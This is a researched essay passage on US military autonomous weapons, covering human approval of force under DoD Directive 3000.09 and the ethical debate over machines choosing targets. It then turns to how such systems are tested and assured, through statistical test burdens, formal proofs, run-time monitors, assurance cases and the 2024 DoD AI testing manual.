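Landreth wrote that Zacharias and colleagues never explicitly linked their redesign of the force to combat efficiency. Commanders who already have working aircraft and budgets need to know which military tasks autonomous systems would do faster, better, more cheaply or more safely. He also expected skepticism about the promise that autonomy would reduce the number of people needed, because complex weapons programs have a mixed record on such promises. He suggested measuring the benefit in concrete units, such as hours of reconnaissance flight per pilot.

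Last, he criticized the comparison with Amazon and Uber. Those companies grew by using what already existed, such as the postal service and privately owned cars, but the civilian economy has little spare capacity for long-range strikes against a defended target. This is a good objection to the book's business model, but not to a shared information network, which is closer to what those companies do.

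Landreth did not raise the ethics of autonomous weapons. In his example of flexible autonomy, an uncrewed aircraft flies itself to the target, and a human pilot then takes control of the weapons.

### Human approval of force

The two volumes differ on how firmly people must keep that control. In the 2015 report, Endsley wrote that human decision making on the use of force is "a fundamental requirement", in keeping with Defense Department directives. In her opening letter, she left authority and responsibility for warfare with airmen.

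The 2019 book describes a short fictional scenario in which uncrewed aircraft patrol a border under a United Nations no-fly zone. When an attack begins, some switch from surveillance to defense, and they can call for a cyberattack on a radar station or missiles from ships offshore. Any plan that involves firing munitions or using other services' forces "would likely require human approval" from an operations center. After enemy missiles hit a city, the aircraft look for survivors and work out what supplies are needed.

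"Would likely require" is a prediction about future rules, which is weaker than Endsley's "requirement". None of the book's six groups of recommendations includes human approval of force. The scenario is also unclear about what the person does. Zacharias and colleagues wrote that approval would keep a human "on the loop", but that phrase usually describes someone who watches a machine and can stop it. Someone who must approve each strike has much tighter control and is usually said to be "in the loop".

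The Pentagon's policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in January 2023. Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither requires a person to approve every shot. A commander could exercise judgment by sending a weapon to attack a certain type of warship within a certain area, and the weapon could then select the ship.

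Endsley's statement is therefore stronger than the directive if she meant that a person must decide on each attack. If the decision to launch such a weapon counts as human decision making, the two are consistent. The scenario in the 2019 book, in which a person approves each plan that involves munitions, describes closer control than the directive requires, though the book's wording is less firm.

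The 2012 directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before use in the field. It exempts some weapons, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks and do not select people as targets. The 2023 version keeps the two reviews and adds a working group to support them. It also refers to the department's ethical principles for AI, which did not exist in 2012, and extends the exemption to supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles.

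The directive and the 2019 book use the word "autonomous" differently. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Phalanx gun, which US warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, can do this. The book would class the Phalanx as automated, since it has one job and a fixed way of doing it. The directive's definition matters most for the use of force, and it doesn't depend on how flexible a machine is. The book's three flexibilities are therefore of little help in deciding which systems need human control.

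Human approval also conflicts with one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy. Zacharias and colleagues listed operating with jammed or broken communications among its benefits, but an aircraft that has lost its link cannot get approval from an operations center. It must hold its fire, attack only targets a person has already chosen, or select targets itself. The 2012 directive forbids semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets if communications fail. The problem does not arise in the book's scenario, where the aircraft stay in contact throughout.

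### Whether a machine should decide to kill

Some critics object to autonomous weapons even when the weapons work as intended. Zacharias and colleagues touched on this in their chapter on trust by listing five articles from a computing magazine, including "The Case for Banning Killer Robots" and "Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons". They called the headlines controversial, then went straight to guidelines for designing and operating such systems.

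Under one set of guidelines, a system should have ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is competence at the task. Integrity means that the system's values are open to inspection and that nobody has corrupted it, for example by tampering with the data it learned from. Benevolence is the belief that the system wants to do no harm to its human teammate. That definition leaves out the people the system might kill, who are the main concern of the ethical objection.

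The book also quotes a warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, taken from an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt should first make certain that its purpose is one they "really desire". His warning is about machines that pursue the wrong goal. The objection that no machine should choose whom to kill is different, because it applies even when a weapon pursues exactly the goal its commander intended. Russell has campaigned for a ban on weapons that make that choice.

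The best-known arguments for that objection predate both volumes of *Autonomous Horizons*. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody may be fairly held responsible when a weapon that makes its own choices commits what would otherwise be a war crime. In his view, the programmer and the commander could not have foreseen the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a United Nations human rights investigator, argued that letting machines decide who dies may violate human dignity, however accurate they are.

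Better design can help answer Sparrow's argument, because a commander can more reasonably answer for a weapon whose behavior is predictable. But Zacharias and colleagues also wanted two properties that make prediction harder. A system that learns from experience may not behave as it did when the commander last saw it tested, and a group with emergent behavior may do something nobody planned. Better design does not answer Heyns's dignity argument, which would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

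On the other side, the roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the moral argument that robots might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, because a robot feels no fear or anger and need not shoot first to protect itself. If he is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. But his argument depends on machines that can tell civilians from combatants in the confusion of war, and AFRL's appendix to the 2019 book notes that an AI can confidently label a school bus an ostrich. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but an enemy will also try to fool it.

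Kendall, who left office as Secretary of the Air Force in 2025, predicts in *Lethal Autonomy* (2026) that AI and autonomous weapons will make today's armed forces almost entirely obsolete, according to the publisher's description. If he is right, a country that gives up such weapons could lose to one that does not. That is a strong reason to develop the technology or to seek a treaty that binds both sides, but it does not show that it is acceptable to let a machine choose its human targets.

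Speed is the strongest practical argument for letting a machine fire by itself, and it is most convincing in defense. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, and shooting down a missile kills nobody. The directive already allows weapons for this kind of defense. The argument is much weaker when a commander has hours to plan an attack on people, because asking a person to approve the target takes little time as long as the communications link works.

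## Testing systems that cannot be checked exhaustively

A commander who lets a machine act without asking first needs good evidence of how it will behave, and for most weapons that evidence comes from tests. In his 2015 testimony to Congress, Zacharias gave four reasons why autonomous systems are harder to test.

Complex software can behave in ways its designers did not foresee, and nobody can test it under every possible condition. The system also reacts to its sensors, its radio links and a changing environment, which multiplies the combinations to test. For example, if 20 conditions such as wind, light and signal strength can each take five values, there are about 95 trillion combinations, which would take three million years to test at one per second.

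The third difficulty is that many autonomous systems work with human teammates, who have to take part in the tests in real time, which limits the number of runs. The last is that a system that learns may behave differently after a test than it did during it, so it may need new tests, and perhaps a new certificate, as it gains experience.

The number of combinations is the problem testers can do most about. In the example above, 50 well-chosen runs can include every pair of values. Those runs would reveal a fault that appears only in low sun and heavy rain, but they could miss one that needs four conditions at once. The method also depends on testers having listed the right 20 conditions, because a brittle system fails in situations that nobody listed.

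Learning is harder to deal with because it weakens the evidence testers already have. By 2015, a Defense Department working group had responded with a "life cycle" approach, in which testing continues for as long as a system is in use.

### Licensing machines like pilots

Zacharias also told Congress, in a single sentence, that research was under way on licensing autonomous systems somewhat as governments license pilots. Engineers certify an aircraft part by checking it against a list of requirements. Nobody can check a pilot's brain that way, so an examiner watches the candidate fly and infers from this small sample that the candidate will cope with many other situations. The license covers certain kinds of aircraft and flying, and the pilot has to keep passing checks. Examiners could likewise license an autonomous system first for daylight flights over an empty range, then for harder jobs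 as it passed more tests, and re-examine it after it learned something new.

An examiner can infer less from a machine's flight test than from a student pilot's. A student who lands well in a crosswind can surely tell a runway from a canal, because nearly everyone can, but a machine that handles the crosswind perfectly might still land in the canal. A flaw in a licensed program is also present in every aircraft that runs it, whereas one pilot's bad habit endangers one aircraft. However, a fleet builds up a record much faster than any single pilot.

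*Should you Rely on That AI?* (2024) is a report on a 2021 workshop from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory. It suggests that a fully dynamic system could be certified only for the contexts in which testers had checked it. That is safer, but it gives up much of the flexibility that makes such a system worth having.

### Why a second copy of the software does not help

In appendix I of the 2019 book, Zacharias and colleagues explained why engineers can't simply test autonomous systems the way they test other safety-critical equipment. Engineers normally list the hazards, work out which combinations of faults could cause them, and design the system so that each hazard is very unlikely. When the acceptable risk is tiny, tests alone can't show that a design meets it, so engineers also rely on features such as redundancy.

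These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an aircraft has two independent parts, needs only one of them, and each fails with probability 0.00003 per trial:

0.00003 × 0.00003 = 0.0000000009

Both parts fail together about once in a billion trials. To support that figure, testers need only show that each part is reliable enough, which takes about 100,000 trials without a failure for 95% confidence. Testing the two parts together would take more than three billion trials.

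If the parts are instead two copies of one program that receive the same inputs, a logic error affects both at the same moment, so they fail together as often as one does, about once in 33,000 trials. This happened on the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its two navigation units, which ran the same software, shut down within a tenth of a second of each other when a number grew too large for the program to convert, and the rocket was lost less than a minute after launch.

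Hardware backups can also fail together, as when a fire destroys two pumps at once. Engineers can use different programs instead of identical copies, but different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests and found that they failed together far more often than chance would predict.

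Without redundancy, the burden of proof falls back on testing. To show how heavy it is, the appendix cites work by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), they calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a fatal crash to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If F is the probability of a failure in each mile, the probability of n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F, that probability must fall to 1 − C, which gives:

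n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one fatal crash occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

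Injuries are more common, so the same calculation requires less driving for them, about four million miles. But the miles can be added together only if the cars and conditions stay much the same, and strictly speaking each software update restarts the count. Military systems have no comparable mileage to draw on.

### Proofs, monitors and simulations

Zacharias and colleagues concluded that testing would need a combination of old and new methods. Each can supply evidence that ordinary tests cannot, but each also has limits beyond which it fails.

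Formal methods use mathematical proof. Engineers describe a system and its requirements in precise terms, and software checks whether anything the description allows would break a requirement. A proof covers every case, which no number of test flights can do. It can also expose bad requirements before anyone builds the system. Suppose a drone must fly home whenever it loses its radio link, and must never cross a certain border. The two rules conflict if the drone can reach a place from which every route home crosses the border.

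Engineers can prove properties of each part of a large system and then combine the results. For example, they might prove that an altimeter is accurate to 10 meters except in steep turns, and that a flight controller avoids the ground whenever the altimeter is that accurate. Together, these results show that the aircraft avoids the ground except, possibly, in steep turns.

A proof applies only to the description, which may be wrong or incomplete. Somebody also has to write the requirement in mathematics, which is easy for "stay above 100 meters" but hard for "do not attack civilians", because that would have to become a statement about camera pixels. Zacharias and colleagues did not expect full proofs for artificial neural networks. They suggested proving narrower facts, such as the range of outputs a network can produce, and using those to support other methods.

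Run-time assurance handles faults that remain once the system is in use. A monitor watches the system and overrides it when it breaks a safety rule, much as Auto-GCAS overrides a pilot. Engineers can keep the monitor simple enough to check thoroughly, even if the system itself is complex or still learning.

But the monitor needs a rule it can check and a safe action to take. Auto-GCAS has both, because it can calculate when the aircraft will hit the ground and can pull up. A monitor meant to stop attacks on ambulances would have to recognize ambulances, which is the task the weapon might get wrong. The monitor also needs testing. Zacharias (2021), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a set of slides from his time at the test office, summed this up as "homunculi all the way up". A homunculus is a little man inside the head who supposedly explains how a person thinks, but whose own thinking would have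 to be explained by another little man.

Simulation lets testers run huge numbers of cases cheaply, including some too dangerous to try in the air. But its results are only as good as the simulated world, and the 2008 study that Zacharias co-edited had described how hard it is to validate models of human behavior. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, met a version of this problem with its dogfighting AI, which easily beat a human pilot in simulation. DARPA then put the AI in a real aircraft with a test pilot who could switch it off. Many of the novel maneuvers that had excited the developers led the pilots to switch it off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Success in the simulator had not settled whether a person would accept the maneuvers in flight, though the account does not show that the maneuvers were bad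 or that the pilots were wrong to stop them.

ARLIS proposed adding simulated operators to such tests but said they should never completely replace real ones. The proposal resembles Zacharias's work on simulated pilots in the 1990s, and the simulated operators would need the validation that his models lacked.

Zacharias and colleagues also wanted testing to be more sequential, with each stage building on the last. Early results can show testers where performance starts to fall off, so they can use expensive flights to test those conditions and drop a bad design sooner. This saves money, but testers still need long experience with a system when the failure they are looking for is very rare. Results from an early version are also a poor guide to a later one if retraining has changed the system's behavior.

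### Assurance cases

An assurance case combines these kinds of evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that a drone will stay inside a test range. Narrower claims support it, each with its own evidence: a proof that the software turns the drone back at the boundary, flight tests of its navigation, and trials of a device that cuts the engine if the drone leaves the range anyway. A reviewer can see what each claim depends on and where the evidence is weak.

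Zacharias and colleagues expected assurance cases to play "a key role" because interactions between complex systems produce surprises, some with no identifiable root cause. Engineers can revise an assurance case each time they discover a surprise. The Pentagon's chief AI office (CDAO) put the approach into a slogan, "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence", in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022).

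An assurance case needs a reviewer who is free to reject it, because even a tidy argument can be wrong, especially when the people writing it want the system approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, a kind of assurance case, had missed the dangers that caused the crash, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was already safe.

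### Zacharias at the operational test office

The operational test office exists to provide such independent review for US weapons. It approves test plans, evaluates how systems perform under realistic conditions and reports to Congress and Pentagon leaders, who use its findings when deciding whether to produce a weapon. There is little public record of Zacharias's own work as the office's chief scientist. Its annual reports present the office's views and do not show what he contributed.

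At the 2021 workshop, Zacharias sat on a panel about simulation, training and assurance cases. ARLIS quotes him as saying that whoever gets the edge in testing and verification will "have the edge on AI". The report's nine recommendations are ARLIS's own.

In slides from July 2021, Zacharias repeated the main concerns of his testimony and added others. The military usually decides how it wants to fight, writes requirements, develops technology to meet them and then tests it. With a flexible machine, people may discover new ways to fight as they learn what it can do, so the plan and the machine change together and testers have no fixed standard to measure against. He also warned that an enemy could corrupt training data, or design a cyberattack to distort a system's perception slightly instead of shutting it down. A slight distortion would be easier to miss in a test than a shutdown.

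Zacharias recommended building "cognitive instrumentation" into autonomous systems, tools that record and explain how the systems reach decisions. Testers could then see why a system succeeded, which matters when they can observe only a fraction of the cases it will face. He also wanted the military to train the person and machine as a team before testing them together, and to supplement subjective judgments of risk with formal assurance arguments. His reading list included a 2018 NATO paper on licensing, but he did not recommend licensing himself.

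According to the slides, the office had started to receive test plans with partly autonomous components and was working on interim guidelines for them. Zacharias still described *Autonomous Horizons* as a future set of three volumes, with the third covering testing. The slides show what he advised, but not whether the office acted on it.

### Pentagon testing since 2021

Two years later, a National Academies committee found that the Air Force still had no standard way to test AI (*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Projects had improvised their own methods, and the operational test office had not published formal guidance. Nobody below the Secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes across the department, so the committee recommended appointing a senior official to lead those changes.

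The committee thought the Air Force's long experience of testing aircraft was a good starting point, but it identified a persistent problem in deciding what requirements to test against when a system's behavior can change as it takes in data. It also identified security as a problem. Some hidden attacks may be undetectable until triggered, and defenses designed for known attacks work poorly against new ones. Making a model more resistant to attack also often makes it perform worse. However, many attacks in the research literature require free access to the model, which the committee thought an enemy was unlikely to get.

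The office's formal rules arrived in December 2024 with the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual separates the data for an AI model into four sets:

| Data set | Purpose | Available to developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Yes |
| Validation | Measures learning and helps adjust the model's settings | Yes |
| Test | Checks the finished model, using the same data for developers and testers | Yes |
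| Independent test | Checks the model on realistic new cases, including faulty inputs | No |

Testers withhold the last set so that developers cannot tune a model to pass it. By the formula above, if a model makes no errors on about 300 independent cases, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, but only for the conditions those cases represent.

The manual also requires testers to assess whether users can predict what a system will do, including when it leaves its operating envelope. Once the system is in service, testers must support monitoring, detect when incoming data no longer resemble the original data, and help provide ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

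This resembles what Zacharias recommended in 2021, but that is weak evidence that he influenced it. He had left the office three years earlier, and the Defense Department's working group had favored testing throughout a system's life since at least 2015. Douglas Schmidt, then the office's director, approved the manual. By that September, Jeremy Werner was chief scientist, according to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024).

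The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Its procedures would therefore not cover DARPA's dogfighting AI, which used reinforcement learning, or a planning aid built on a chatbot. The manual nevertheless tells testers to prepare for "hallucinations", a characteristic failure of generative AI. The excluded systems still fall under the Pentagon's general testing rules, which were not written for them.

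In May 2025, five months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. Schmidt, by then the former director, discussed the order's smaller workforce and greater reliance on automation in Fed Gov Today's *The Pentagon's AI Gamble* (2025), and raised concerns about validating cheap, quickly built systems. The cuts leave fewer independent people to question test plans and results, though they do not directly reduce the number of tests, because the armed services' test agencies run most operational tests.

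The Department of Defense has continued to add guidance for earlier stages of development. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February 2025, and it completed another for autonomous systems that September (Department of Defense, 2025). In the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the office responsible for developmental testing acknowledges that the necessary methods and tools "are still emerging".

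Some tests could become easier. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends revising test safety rules for uncrewed systems, because a crash may be expensive but puts fewer lives at risk. Josh Wallin, who wrote the report, also warned against treating all AI alike, because software for personnel records does not need the same tests as a weapon.

Rapid updates are harder to accommodate. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in 2025 that the department was "not well postured yet" to test AI. He expected wartime updates within hours or days, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, and suggested training people in combat units to test them on the spot. At that pace, no version would be in use long enough to build much of a track record. Testers would have to rely on parts that stay the same, such as a run-time monitor, and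 on quick checks that an update had not broken anything important.
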